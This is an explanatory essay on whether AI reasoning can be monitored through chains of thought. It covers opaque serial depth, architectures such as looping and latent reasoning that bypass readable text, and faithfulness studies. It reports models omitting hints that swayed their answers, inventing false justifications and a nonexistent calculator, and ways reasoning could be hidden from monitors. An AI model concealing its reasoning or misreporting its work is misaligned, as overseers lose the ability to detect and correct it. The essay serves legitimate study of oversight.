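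Suppose a transformer has 40 layers. While it processes the sixth token of a text, layer 21 can use what layer 20 produced at the fifth token. Layer 3 can't, because attention in each layer only has access to what the layer below produced, at the same position or an earlier one. Each step that builds on an earlier result must therefore happen in a higher layer, so a chain of such steps can span at most 40 layers. A longer prompt gives the network more positions to compute at, but it doesn't raise this limit. To use a late layer's result in the early layers, the model has to write a token and process it as input.

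Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) argue in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* that hard tasks require a model to think out loud. These tasks need working memory to store intermediate results, and a transformer has to use its chain of thought as that memory for any long enough series of dependent steps. Models first learn language by imitating human writing, so they tend to use words in the chain of thought much as people do, which lets people read it. The most severe harms, such as a model secretly copying its own weights to another computer, probably need long planning, so some of that planning should appear in the text.

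The argument covers only reasoning that a model has to write down. Models also write down steps they could have done silently, which Korbak and colleagues call a propensity. A model could lose this propensity in training and still do the task.

They also acknowledge gaps in the argument. Some dangerous acts may need little reasoning. A model could start using words with meanings that people can't decode, or write down only the harmless part of its reasoning. And as models learn to do more within their activations, fewer tasks will require written reasoning.

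### Depth and planning

Complexity theorists study limits of this kind with circuits. A circuit is a network of simple operations, and its depth is the length of the longest path from an input to an output. If every operation had its own processor, the depth would be the time the computation takes. Adding eight numbers takes seven additions but a depth of three, because a circuit can add four pairs at once, then two pairs, then one.

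*Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) summarises what theorists have proved about transformers. If the number of layers is fixed, a circuit can do the same computation with a depth that, depending on the assumptions, either stays constant as the text gets longer or grows only with the logarithm of its length. Theorists believe, but have not proved, that some problems need more depth than this even though an ordinary computer can solve them step by step in reasonable time. One of these is planning in a Markov decision process, where actions have uncertain results and earn rewards.

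This result concerns how the required depth grows with the problem, so it doesn't stop a particular network from planning in a small world such as the corridor. Christos Papadimitriou and John Tsitsiklis, who proved the result about Markov decision processes in 1987, also showed that a parallel computer can plan quickly when chance plays no part in the results of actions. It can find all the two-step routes, join them into four-step routes, and join those into eight-step routes, so ten rounds are enough for a route of 1,024 steps. Brinkmann and colleagues' small transformer similarly built pieces of a path in parallel and joined them. A network could therefore find a long route in a few layers without going through it in order.

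### Counting the steps

Brown-Cohen and colleagues define opaque serial depth to measure how much serial computation a model can do without passing through anything people can read. They treat a model's whole computation on a prompt as one large circuit and mark the readable points, such as the written tokens. The opaque serial depth is the length of the longest path with no readable point between its ends.

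More exactly, each readable point is some function f of earlier readable points, and the depth of f is that of the shallowest circuit that computes it:

depth(f) = min over circuits C of (longest path in C)

The opaque serial depth is the largest of these values. The definition excludes circuits whose size grows faster than a polynomial in the network's parameter count. Without this condition, an enormous look-up table could replace the computation, as the memorised table did in the corridor.

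Finding the shallowest circuit for a real network is impractical, so the researchers count the steps in the network's own operations, which gives an upper bound on that circuit's depth. Adding or multiplying two numbers counts as one step, as does applying a function to a single number. Summing n numbers takes log₂ n steps, rounded up.

One example is a network with one input, two hidden layers of four units each, and one output. Each hidden unit replaces negative results with zero.

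- In the first hidden layer, each unit multiplies the input by a weight and applies the cut-off, which takes 1 + 1 = 2 steps.
- In the second, each unit multiplies four numbers by weights, sums them and applies the cut-off, which takes 1 + 2 + 1 = 4 steps.
- The output multiplies four numbers by weights and sums them, which takes 1 + 2 = 3 steps.

The total is 2 + 4 + 3 = 9.

At the longest text each can handle, Google's Gemma 3 models have bounds of 4,490 steps (1 billion parameters), 6,206 (4 billion), 8,754 (12 billion) and 11,662 (27 billion). The bound for the largest is 11,322 + 20 × log₂ T, where T is the number of tokens, so doubling the length of the text adds only 20 steps. Each step is a single arithmetic operation, and one step of reasoning may take a great many. In the silent sum described earlier, Opus 4.5 went through three results in a whole forward pass.

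The researchers also work out how the depth grows in other designs. Let L be the number of layers, D the number of activations at each position, and K the number of reasoning steps before the answer. Leaving out constant factors, the depth grows as follows:

transformer: L × (log T + log D)

recurrent network: (L + T) × log D

continuous latent reasoning: K × L × (log T + log D)

A recurrent network passes its activations from each token to the next, so unreadable computation can continue through the whole text. In continuous latent reasoning, a transformer feeds its final activations back in as its next input instead of writing a token. With 40 layers, 4,096 activations per position, 1,024 tokens and 500 reasoning steps, the three formulas give depth limits of 880 for an ordinary transformer, 12,768 for a recurrent network and 440,000 for continuous latent reasoning. If a model could also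 store activations in a permanent memory and read them back in later conversations, no formula based on these quantities would limit its depth.

### Which steps count as readable

All these figures depend on which points count as readable. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest checking whether people can answer questions about the model's reasoning from what they see at a point, or considering what training has optimised that point to do. Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026), in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, turn the second suggestion into a rule. A step counts as readable if it meets three conditions:

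- The model first learned to produce human-understandable material there, such as text, code or images.
- Its developers have not added outputs of another kind.
- They have not changed the model so that it treats the tokens as a different type of data.

The third condition is needed because a developer could use a natural language autoencoder to turn a model's activations into English after every pass, then back into activations for the next one. Every step would look like text, but training would have optimised the words to carry activations, so they might no longer mean what they appear to mean. Sheffield and colleagues count such steps as opaque.

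The rule counts a chain of thought as readable even if ordinary training makes it garbled. This is deliberate, because it lets a company work out a model's depth before training it. But it also means that a low depth doesn't guarantee that anyone can follow what the model writes.

Sheffield and colleagues also count operations more generously, allowing any function of two 32-bit numbers as one step. Their bound for the smallest Gemma 3 model is 1,954, less than half of Brown-Cohen and colleagues' 4,490, so figures from the two methods are not comparable. For a standard transformer with L layers, D activations per position and T tokens, their approximation is

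depth ≈ L × (4 log₂ D + log₂ T + 17)

with the logarithms rounded up. With 4,096 activations and 1,024 tokens, each layer adds 48 + 10 + 17 = 75 steps. Doubling the number of activations raises this to 79, while doubling the number of layers doubles the total.

Developers have mostly made models larger in ways that add little depth. Across open models, Sheffield and colleagues find that depth has grown roughly with the fourth root of the number of parameters active per token, so a model with 16 times as many active parameters would be about twice as deep. If training compute keeps growing fivefold a year, they expect depth to grow by about 22 per cent a year, doubling every three to four years. By their count, no open model that reasons in written text has a depth above 17,000.

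The step count can be misleading. In DeepSeek-V4-Pro, one of the deepest open models, 12,200 of the steps come from a procedure that repeatedly rescales 16 numbers in every layer. Sheffield and colleagues accept that this procedure could not support any hidden reasoning and call the result a flaw in their definition.

### What fits within the limit

A limit on depth doesn't restrict how much a network can compute in parallel. In the corridor, predicting the results of both steps takes no more depth than predicting the result of one. With four possible moves at each of ten steps, a network with enough room could follow all 1,048,576 sequences at once and pick the best in 20 rounds of pairwise comparison. No real network is likely to have that much room, but the example shows that comparing many short futures, as in claim 5, needs much less depth than following a long one, as in claim 4.

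A network can also use extra positions to do more computation in parallel. In *Let's Think Dot by Dot* (2024), Jacob Pfau, William Merrill and Samuel Bowman trained small transformers on problems such as finding whether any three items in a list add up to zero. The models could solve hard versions if they first wrote a row of dots, but not if they had to answer at once. These filler tokens are meaningless to a reader, but each one gives the network another position at which to check some of the combinations, and later positions can use the results through attention. The dots don't lengthen the chain of sequential steps, because they carry no results back to the first layer. The models also needed specially designed training to learn to use the dots this way.

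Memorised shortcuts let a network skip steps. Leela's policy network chooses good moves with 15 layers partly because it learned from the results of searches that took far more computation. Training can also teach a model to skip steps in its written reasoning. In *Learning through Internalization*, Tsilivis, Joshi and colleagues (2026) trained transformers to write out every step of a task, then gradually removed the written steps from the training examples.

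One of their tasks was a counter that keeps only the remainder after division by n. With n = 3 and a starting state of 0, the inputs 2, 1, 2 and 2 produce the states 2, 0, 2 and 1. This has the form of a rollout, although the model doesn't choose the inputs. Transformers with four layers failed to learn sequences of 15 to 25 inputs when the examples showed only the final state, but succeeded when the examples showed all the states. After the gradual removal, many could still give the correct final state without writing anything in between. The method also worked on a task in which the order of the inputs matters.

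Some networks with a single layer succeeded, and among networks with the same number of parameters, wide ones did better than deep ones. Networks with 25 layers, enough to give each of 25 states its own layer, did poorly. These results suggest that the missing steps did not move into the layers, one state per layer. A shallow network has to find another method. In the example, it could add all the inputs to get 7 and take the remainder, 1, without computing the states in between. A correct final state is therefore weak evidence for claim 4, because a model that has absorbed a rollout from its written reasoning may predict the final state without simulating the rollout.

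Networks that no longer wrote the steps were much less likely than networks that did to stay accurate on sequences whose totals were skewed compared with those in training. In two runs that the researchers followed closely, accuracy on these unfamiliar sequences declined as they removed more of the written steps. The researchers suspect that a small network struggles to learn a reliable way of combining many inputs at once.

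Training on written steps can also give a model an ability it would be unlikely to learn otherwise. The model can later use that ability without writing the steps, with no increase in depth. Tsilivis and colleagues proved that a simplified one-layer transformer can learn a related task efficiently from written steps and then answer in a single pass. Learning the same task directly from the answers is computationally hard.

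### Feeding activations back

Some designs remove the limit by giving late results another way back to the early layers. Researchers at Meta introduced one such design, Coconut, in 2024. It uses continuous latent reasoning, which feeds the model's activations back as input instead of a written token. A thousand steps of this would make the opaque serial depth a thousand times that of a single pass. It also lets more information pass from one step to the next. In Sheffield and colleagues' worked example, a Gemma 3 model has a vocabulary of 262,144 tokens, so one token can carry at most 18 bits from one pass to the next. The model's activations at one position are 1,152 numbers of 16 bits each, so feeding those back could carry up to 18,432 bits, or 1,024 times as much.

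Full-bandwidth transformers, a design from 2026, pass activations forward alongside the written text. Such a model can produce an ordinary-looking chain of thought while running a second, unreadable one for the entire length of the text. Korbak and colleagues' argument would no longer apply, because the text would not be the model's only working memory.

Recurrent-depth models, also called looped transformers, make a smaller change by running the same layers several times before writing each token. Sebastian Raschka, who writes about the design of language models, describes two open examples. Nanbeige4.2-3B runs its 22 layers twice, and Ouro-Thinking 2.6B runs its 48 layers four times, for a total of 192 layer runs. Looping adds about as much depth and computation as extra layers would, but saves the memory their weights would need. A model that runs 22 layers twice is therefore no deeper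 than an ordinary one with 44. Looping becomes a larger concern if developers use many more passes, or if early layers can read what later passes stored at previous tokens, because the unreadable path would then grow with the length of the text.

The Sokoban network used this kind of recurrence to plan, but it was small and built for one game, so it doesn't show how well a looped language model would plan.

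DiffusionGemma, a language model from Google DeepMind, is harder to classify. It starts with a block of random tokens and revises the whole block up to 48 times. Between rounds it passes on the current tokens and, for each position, a list of numbers that blends the tokens it considers likely. Engels, McDougall and colleagues (2026) calculate bounds on its opaque serial depth in *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?*. The bound for the corresponding Gemma 4 model is 21,235. If DiffusionGemma's lists are unreadable, the longest path runs through all 48 rounds and its bound is 608,016, or 28.6 times the Gemma 4 figure. If they are readable, its bound is 23,571, or 1.1 times that figure. The model usually stops after 12 to 16 rounds, so the higher bound is usually about three times too large.

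To find out which figure is more appropriate, the researchers cut the lists to the eight most likely tokens at each position, or to those with a probability above 3 per cent. Neither restriction lowered the model's scores on tests of coding, mathematics and science. Most tokens above a probability threshold matched or resembled the final token at that position or a nearby one. The lists therefore seem to contain mainly guesses about the wording, which supports the lower figure.

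Sheffield and colleagues still classify DiffusionGemma as having high depth, because it did not learn to produce these lists by imitating anything people can read. They doubt researchers will be able to interpret such states as models grow. Engels and colleagues agree that their result may not hold for other designs, or after a lot of reinforcement learning. Readable snapshots also don't show how the model gets from one to the next. Any token in the block can change in any round, and later words can influence earlier ones.

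### The dispute over Astra

In early September 2026, just before OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, the news site The Information reported that the model used looping. Kahn (2026) collected reactions in *AI experts worry OpenAI's Astra model may be a dangerous step*. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, wrote that if the report was true, the company seemed to be violating one of the industry's few red lines. Several experts worried less about Astra itself than that other companies would follow OpenAI in adopting looping and extend it until nobody could read a model's reasoning. According to Kahn, OpenAI researchers said the company had limited its use of looping to keep the reasoning legible. Raschka thinks Astra probably uses looping but treats this as unconfirmed.

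Constantin (2026) reported in *Astra appears to think without showing its work* that safety researchers also observed that Astra appears to do less of its reasoning in visible text. OpenAI's own evaluation found something similar. The Stack, a technology news site, quotes the company as saying that Astra often writes shorter chains of thought that leave out evidence of misbehaviour, and more often writes almost nothing. OpenAI said it was confident that changes to the architecture had not caused this, and linked it to Astra's ability to do tasks without first putting them into words.

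Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist and a co-author of *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, replied to the concerns about looping by saying that the computation graph of OpenAI's current frontier models, including Astra, was within a factor of two of the depth of GPT-4's, a model from 2023. If he is right, Astra cannot be doing anything like a thousand steps of continuous latent reasoning between tokens.

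Doubling the depth of a transformer could still be a large change. At the rate Sheffield and colleagues estimate, ordinary scaling would take three to four years to do it. They say OpenAI's models just before Astra may have been somewhat shallower than GPT-4, so Astra could be two or three times as deep as its predecessors. They consider it unclear why Astra's reasoning is shorter, but say the public evidence is consistent with greater depth being a significant part of the cause.

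A few days later, Pachocki (2026) wrote in *An Alien Mind* that OpenAI was becoming progressively less able to rely on monitoring chains of thought. He gave three reasons: models' reasoning increasingly mixes with messages and tool use that developers have to supervise, models are getting better at manipulating their own reasoning, and better pretraining has made them much smarter even when they write no reasoning.

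The third reason doesn't require greater depth. Opaque serial depth is an upper bound on the serial work a network can do, and a better-trained network may get more out of the same layers, as Tsilivis and colleagues' small transformers did. Pachocki's statement about depth could therefore be correct even if Astra does much more unwritten reasoning than earlier models. OpenAI could test how much looping contributes by training two models that differ only in whether they loop, and comparing how much each needs to write to solve the same problems. Outside researchers cannot examine Astra's architecture because OpenAI has not released its weights.

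## Does written reasoning report what was computed inside?

Even when a model writes out its reasoning, the text can differ from what the network computed. Tests of faithfulness, which compare the two, measure at least three different things: whether the text mentions what influenced the answer (acknowledgement), whether changing the text would change the answer (dependence), and whether the written steps match the steps the network took internally (correspondence).

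Suppose the prompt for a multiple-choice question adds that a professor favours C. The model writes an argument for C without mentioning the professor, then answers C because of that argument. If the professor's opinion prompted the argument, the text fails to acknowledge that influence, even though the answer depends on the text. Now suppose the model writes "The professor says C, so the answer is C", but would have answered C without writing anything. This text acknowledges the professor's opinion, but the answer doesn't depend on the text.

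Written reasoning can match a model's internal computation at one level of detail but not at another. A model that multiplies 17 by 24 may write 17 × 20 = 340, 17 × 4 = 68 and 340 + 68 = 408, and use each of these results internally. But it may compute each one by a method that the text doesn't describe.

In *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) set a demanding standard that combines these questions. Every written step must matter to the answer, the answer must come from the written reasoning, and the text must disclose all the critical causes. They also ask for sound reasoning, though they concede that a model can reason badly and report that reasoning accurately. They don't require the text to describe every internal computation.

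### Influences that the text leaves out

In 2023, Miles Turpin and colleagues showed that a prompt can bias a model's answer without the model mentioning it. As Barez and colleagues describe it, the researchers reordered multiple-choice options so that the correct one was always in the same position, such as B. GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 then often chose that position on new questions, even when it was wrong, and accuracy fell by as much as 36 per cent. The models wrote detailed arguments for the wrong answers and never mentioned the pattern.

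In 2025, Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic ran a similar test on Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek R1, which, unlike the earlier models, were trained to reason at length. They added a hint to each question, such as a professor's opinion or a line of "metadata" containing an answer. When a model used the hint, Claude mentioned it 25 per cent of the time and R1 39 per cent. For the class of hints that included a statement that the model had gained unauthorised access to the answer, Claude mentioned the hint 41 per cent of the time and R1 19 per cent.

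The texts that omitted the hints were longer on average than those that mentioned them, so the models were not leaving them out to save space. Training Claude on hard mathematics and coding problems made it mention hints more often at first, but the rate levelled off at 28 per cent on one set of questions and 20 per cent on another.

The researchers then rewarded a model for choosing wrong answers that matched the hints. It learned to do so in more than 99 per cent of cases, but in most test settings it mentioned the hint less than 2 per cent of the time. It often invented reasons why the wrong answer was right, which is more serious than leaving out the hint because it gives readers a false account of the choice.

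Kerem Zaman and Shashank Srivastava think the hint test often treats an incomplete text as a false one. Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, tested three small models from the Llama and Gemma families. At least 80 per cent of the texts failed to mention a hint that had changed the answer. The researchers then sampled many answers to each question and calculated the chance that at least one of k texts would mention the hint. If n sampled answers followed the hint and c of their texts mentioned it, the chance is

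faithful@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. With ten such answers, two of which mention the hint, the chance is 0.2 for one text and about 0.78 for five. For the professor hint, the measure reached almost 0.9 with 16 texts from Gemma 3 4B, but stayed below 0.5 for the two Llama models. For metadata and for black squares marking an option, extra samples hardly helped.

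The measure rises with k whenever a model occasionally mentions the hint, even if all the other texts give made-up reasons. Zaman and Srivastava take the rise as evidence that many texts are merely incomplete. It shows only that the model can mention the hint's influence, which is of little help to someone reading a single answer.

Later tests show how much the percentages depend on the set-up. When researchers repeated the hint experiment on thirty models in 2026, every model followed some wrong hints, although newer Claude models did so less often than older ones. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models were among those that followed wrong hints most often, and they rarely mentioned those hints. All thirty models acknowledged wrong hints more often than correct ones, by a median of 34 percentage points.

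Part of that gap may come from the models solving problems on a second attempt. A correct hint can change an answer only if the model first got it wrong, and a model that then gets it right may have solved the problem without the hint. When the researchers excluded questions that a model had ever solved unaided, the median gap fell to 19 points.

The same researchers found R1 much more open about hints than Chen and colleagues had. The choice of judge, the language model that decides whether each text acknowledges the hint, may explain part of the difference. With Claude 3 Opus, an older model, as the judge, the result was close to Chen and colleagues' figure. Many of the newest models show users only a summary of their reasoning, so the original text might mention a hint that the summary omits. *Lie to Me* (2026) cites evidence that faithfulness depends on the task and the structure of the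 reasoning as well as on the model, so a single percentage can't describe how faithful a model is.

Researchers can also look for unmentioned influences without planting any. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) describes experiments in which researchers varied prompts to find what affects a model's choice. In one example, Qwen3-8B's text wrongly explained a choice by the fame of the cartoon *Phineas and Ferb*. In other cases, the text gave no false reason but left out too much for a reader to predict what the model would do. Giving a predictor interpretability tools as well as the text did not improve its predictions.

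All these tests concern influences in the prompt. They don't check whether the text mentions rejected options, so a model could silently predict the result of an action, reject the action, and still pass all of them.

### Answers that do not depend on the text

Researchers can more easily test whether an answer depends on the written reasoning, by changing the text and seeing if the answer changes. In separate tests, Lanham and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, cut a model's reasoning short and made the model answer immediately, inserted a mistake and let the model continue, or replaced the reasoning with meaningless filler. If the answer stays the same, it probably didn't depend on the original text, and the reasoning may be post hoc.

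The results varied considerably between tasks. Models relied on the text most in AQuA (algebra problems) and LogiQA (logic problems), possibly because they could not do these tasks well without writing. But across tasks, the amount of post-hoc reasoning was not strongly related to how much writing improved accuracy.

According to *Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness as Disguised Accuracy*, which re-examined the measure, Lanham and colleagues tested models from 810 million to 175 billion parameters. Answers depended most on the written reasoning in a model with 13 billion. A very small model may be unable to use its reasoning, while a large one may not need any because the question is too easy for it. A low score on this measure may therefore mean only that the model can answer correctly without the reasoning.

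*The case for CoT unfaithfulness is overstated* (nostalgebraist, 2024) objects in particular to tests that insert mistakes into a model's reasoning. In its analogy, a machine takes control of your voice, makes you say "Everyone in France speaks Italian. The language most commonly spoken in Paris is", and then lets you finish the sentence. If you say "French", the experimenter records that your answer did not follow from your reasoning. But you never believed that everyone in France speaks Italian, so answering "Italian" would have been a lie.

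Inserted mistakes also produce text that the model would be unlikely to write, so the answer may change because the text is unusual. An unchanged answer is ambiguous too because, as with ablation, the model may reach the same result by another route when researchers remove a step.

Zaman and Srivastava tested whether the answer depended on texts that had failed the hint test. In one test, they replaced the whole text with three dots. With the professor hint, this changed the answer in roughly 20 to 40 per cent of cases for Llama 3.2 3B, and usually in fewer than 20 per cent for the other two models. The answer therefore depended on some of these texts, even though they did not acknowledge the hint.

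They also made a model unlearn one written step by adjusting its weights, then checked whether its answer changed when it wrote no reasoning. For Llama 3.2 3B, at least half of the texts they could examine contained a step that changed the answer when unlearned. This is closer to a test of correspondence, because it checks whether the model uses the same knowledge when it answers without writing any reasoning. But it is lenient, since a text passes even if only one of its steps has this effect.

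A third method separates the hint's direct effect from its effect through the text. Let x be the original question and xₕ the question with the hint, and let c and cₕ be the reasoning that the model writes for each. If Y(x, c) is the probability of the hinted answer given a question and a text, the two effects are usually defined as

direct effect = Y(xₕ, c) − Y(x, c)

indirect effect = Y(x, cₕ) − Y(x, c)

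For example, suppose the model gives the hinted answer a probability of 0.1 without the hint or the reasoning written under its influence. Adding only the hint raises this to 0.3, so the direct effect is 0.2. Adding only the reasoning raises it from 0.1 to 0.7, so the indirect effect is 0.6. Zaman and Srivastava found that hints could act through the written reasoning even when it did not mention them. In such cases the reasoning affects the answer but does not show where its argument came from.

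### Opposite questions with the same answer

Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, asked 15 models 4,834 pairs of ordinary questions, such as whether X is south of Y and whether Y is south of X. In each pair, one answer should be yes and the other no. Each model answered every question ten times, reasoning step by step each time.

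One pair of questions compared the Ajay River in India with the Salar de Arizaro, a salt flat in Argentina. When asked whether the river is south of the salt flat, Gemini 2.5 Flash correctly answered no, because India is in the northern hemisphere. When asked whether the salt flat is south of the river, it often answered no again, arguing that "south of" means little for places on different continents. In a larger sample, it answered no 198 times out of 200 to the first question and 126 times out of 200 to the second. Either argument might look reasonable alone, but a model that applied either standard consistently would not give both.

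The researchers counted a pair of questions as unfaithful only if the model's accuracy on the two differed by at least 50 percentage points, the model leaned towards yes or no on questions of that type, and its errors went in the same direction. The share of pairs that were unfaithful was 13.49 per cent for GPT-4o-mini, 7.42 per cent for Claude 3.5 Haiku and 0.37 per cent for DeepSeek R1. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with a small allowance for extended reasoning, had two such pairs, or 0.04 per cent.

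This is consistent with the finding that the same Claude model mentioned hints only 25 per cent of the time. The hint test counts only answers that a known influence changed, while the paired test counts all pairs, and bias may have had no effect on the answers in most of them. The paired test also misses any bias too weak to produce contradictory answers.

Faulty recall could explain some of the contradictions. The wording of a question might affect which facts the model recalls, and its written reasoning might then be faithful but start from wrong facts. In a median of 52 per cent of the unfaithful pairs across eight models, the stated facts changed but the style of argument did not. In a median of 18 per cent, only the style of argument changed, which faulty recall cannot explain.

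More reasoning did not always make answers more consistent. Claude 3.7 Sonnet gave contradictory answers slightly more often when allowed 64,000 reasoning tokens than when allowed 1,024. With 1,024 tokens, it often declined to answer for lack of information, but with 64,000 it sometimes invented reasons for a yes or a no.

Arcuschin and colleagues also checked correct solutions to problems from the Putnam, a difficult mathematics competition for university students. One problem asks which positive integers n allow the equation 2aⁿ + 3bⁿ = 4cⁿ to have solutions in positive integers. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, without extended reasoning, tried one example for n = 2, which failed. It then wrote that after "careful examination" it had found no solutions for any n ≥ 2. Its answer, n = 1, is correct, but the text contains no such examination.

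In separate conversations, the strongest models recognised such steps in their own solutions as illogical. The researchers infer that the models were aware of the errors, but a model may recognise a bad step only when someone asks about it. The illogical step could also be an accurate record of a leap the model made. The model's claim to have examined the other cases carefully is harder to defend, unless it did so in its activations, which nobody checked. Reasoning models took such shortcuts about 17 percentage points less often.

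### Comparing the text with the circuit

To test directly whether written reasoning matches what a network computed, researchers have to know what it computed. Lindsey and colleagues traced the computation for a few short problems in Claude 3.5 Haiku, using the same method as for the "rabbit" couplet. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes the results in plain language.

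When asked for 36 + 59, the model answers 95 without writing any steps. One internal path estimates the sum. Features for adding a number near 36 to a number near 60 lead to a feature for a sum near 92. A parallel path finds the last digit using a kind of memorised table, in which a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 gives a number ending in 5. The model combines the two results to get 95.

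When the researchers asked how it had got the answer, the model replied that it had added 6 and 9 to get 15, carried the 1, and added the tens to get 9, which is the method taught in schools. This partly resembles the path for last digits, but it leaves out the estimate and includes a carry that the researchers did not find. The mismatch probably arose because the model learned to explain arithmetic by imitating people's explanations, but learned to do it by whatever method gave correct answers.

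The model gave this explanation after answering 95, so the answer cannot have depended on it. In the other examples, the model wrote a chain of thought before answering. In one, the model was asked for the square root of 0.64 and wrote that the square root of 64 is 8. Features for the square root of 64 were active, and the model kept getting 8 when the user suggested a different final answer. The written step therefore matched an internal one.

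In another case, the model needed the cosine of 23,423, which it cannot easily calculate. It gave a number and wrote that it had used a calculator, although it had none. The researchers found no sign of a calculation inside the model and concluded that it was guessing, but they couldn't rule out a computation that their method missed.

The result changed when the user suggested that the final answer was 4. The problem required multiplying the cosine by 5, so the model divided 4 by 5, reported that the cosine was 0.8, and then multiplied 0.8 by 5 to get 4. When the researchers suppressed the features for 4, for 5 or for dividing by 5, the model became less likely to write 0.8. When they changed the suggested answer, the calculation changed to produce the new answer.

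The text works forwards from 0.8 to 4, but the network had worked backwards from 4 to get 0.8. The text therefore fails on both acknowledgement and correspondence. It might still pass on dependence, because the model can read the 0.8 it wrote when it does the final multiplication. Similarly, a model writing a plan might first choose an action and then work out which predictions would justify it, and the plan would look like a rollout.

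These cases show that all three patterns occur, but not how often, because the researchers chose the problems with a good idea of what they might find.

### How people explain their own choices

People also give reasons that did not cause their choices. In 1977 the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described an experiment in which shoppers judged the quality of four identical pairs of stockings laid out in a row. Forty per cent chose the pair on the far right and only 12 per cent the pair on the far left. No one mentioned position as a reason, and when the researchers asked about it, nearly everyone denied it had mattered. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people often explain their behaviour using common beliefs about what causes such behaviour, much as an observer would.

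Michael Gazzaniga and Joseph LeDoux found a more dramatic case in a patient whose brain hemispheres had been surgically disconnected. They showed a chicken's claw to the left hemisphere, which controlled his speech, and a snowy scene to the right. He then chose from a set of pictures, picking a chicken with his right hand and a shovel with his left. When asked why, he said that the claw went with the chicken, and that you need a shovel to clean out the chicken shed. His left hemisphere had not received the image of the snow, so he explained the shovel using the information it did have. Gazzaniga called the system that produces such explanations the interpreter.

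Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon argued from 1980 onwards that people's reports of their thinking are reliable when they describe information in working memory. Someone who thinks aloud while multiplying two numbers can report the partial products, because they are in working memory. The same person cannot report how they recognised a digit or recalled that 6 × 4 is 24, because these processes are automatic and only their results reach working memory. People's later explanations of why they did something are less reliable, since they may never have attended to the cause. On this view, Nisbett and Wilson's shoppers were asked about information that had never been in their working memory.

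Claude's explanation of 36 + 59 resembles the shoppers' answers, because the model had already answered and then gave the explanation that people usually give. The patient's explanation is closer to the Putnam solution or the invented cosine, where the model needed a reason to connect the question to an answer that came from elsewhere. Hint tests fall in between, because the model reasons before it answers but may never write down what led it to choose an option.

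A long calculation fits Ericsson and Simon's account better, and in one respect the text is more reliable than a person's speech. People who think aloud have a working memory that nobody else can read, but when a calculation has too many steps for a transformer's layers, the text is the working memory rather than a report on it.

But their account doesn't predict all of a model's omissions. They expected people who think aloud to report what they hold in working memory. A model's reports depend mainly on the J-space, yet the J-space can hold intermediate results that the model never writes, as in Opus 4.5's silent sum. So a chain of thought can omit results that the model could have reported, as well as automatic processes that it couldn't.

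### What the failures show

nostalgebraist argues that most tests of faithfulness reject a very simple picture of how a model works:

question → text → answer

In this picture the answer depends on the text alone. If any other influence reaches the answer, the text counts as unfaithful. But the model might instead work like this:

text ← internal reasoning → answer

Testing whether a model's answer depends on its written reasoning does not show whether the text accurately describes the model's internal reasoning. The description could be perfect even if changing the text had no effect on the answer. One would expect this on easy questions, where a single forward pass is enough. The answer could also depend entirely on the text because the text carried a hidden code, in which case the visible argument would be misleading.

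nostalgebraist later withdrew part of this argument, which had misdescribed the experiment by Turpin and colleagues, but kept the conclusion. Another part is that no explanation of reasonable length could list everything that influenced a decision. People's explanations don't do so either. A professor's opinion that changed the answer is hardly a minor detail, however, so this point excuses some of the omissions in the hint tests but not the invented arguments.

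The best evidence for the defence comes from *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”* (2025), by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. The researchers gave three models mathematics problems that were too hard for them, along with clues to the answers. The models could use these clues only by working them out. One clue was a programmer's note that gave the answer as 4,002 plus the number of characters in a Latin phrase. The phrase has 54 characters, so the answer is 4,056, but a model is unlikely to see this without counting.

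The researchers identified which clues required written reasoning by measuring how much probability a model gave to the right answer when it had to respond at once. They examined 21,272 runs with clues that the models could not use without a chain of thought. A model plausibly left out both its reasoning steps and any mention of the clue in only three runs, and even those may have been labelling errors.

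This standard is looser than the one in the hint tests. A model could write that it had dreamed of multiplying 8 by 2, carry out the rest of the clue's calculation, and pass because the steps are visible. When METR required models to admit that they were using a clue, they did so unreliably, even when the clue was complicated. The result is therefore evidence that written reasoning matches the main steps of a hard task, but not that it acknowledges where those steps came from.

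METR also tested whether a reader could tell that a model had used a clue. The reader was another language model, which saw the problem and the reasoning but not the clue. It detected 99.3 per cent of the runs that used a clue, and about the same share when the clue was simple enough to use without written reasoning. The task is probably easier than it sounds, because reasoning that reaches the answer to a very hard problem without solving it looks suspicious.

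The detector also wrongly flagged 3.8 per cent of honest runs. If a model used a clue in 100 of 100,000 runs, the detector would catch about 99 of them and raise about 3,800 false alarms. It could still help people choose which runs to check. The tests relied on an unnatural prompt to make the models use the clues, because without it Claude 3.7 Sonnet usually ignored them.

Barez and colleagues agree that written reasoning helps with monitoring and that models may rely on it in hard tasks, but they object to treating it as an explanation without further checks. They estimate that 21.7 per cent of 1,000 recent papers on chains of thought build a method or a safety argument on the assumption that the text reflects the model's computation. The share was 14 of 35 among papers on medical AI and 14 of 37 among those on autonomous systems. These figures are sensitive to how the papers are classified.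 In the first version of their paper, from July 2025, Barez and colleagues put the share for autonomous systems at 63 per cent, rather than the current 38 per cent.

They also defend holding models to a stricter standard than people, for three reasons. In important matters, others can check a person's account against documents and other evidence. Training can teach a model to keep an objective out of its text while still acting on it. Researchers can also inspect a model's activations in a way that would be unacceptable with a person's thoughts. The last reason is currently the weakest, because tracing even a short calculation takes hours.

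The two sides disagree more about what people want from the text than about the experiments. METR wants it to contain enough information to reveal bad behaviour, which even a partial record may do. Barez and colleagues want it to show why a decision was right, and an omission can make it useless for that purpose. Arcuschin and colleagues make a similar distinction, saying that written reasoning is better for discounting an answer than for certifying one. A contradiction in the text is a reason to distrust the answer, but a convincing argument may have played no part in producing it.

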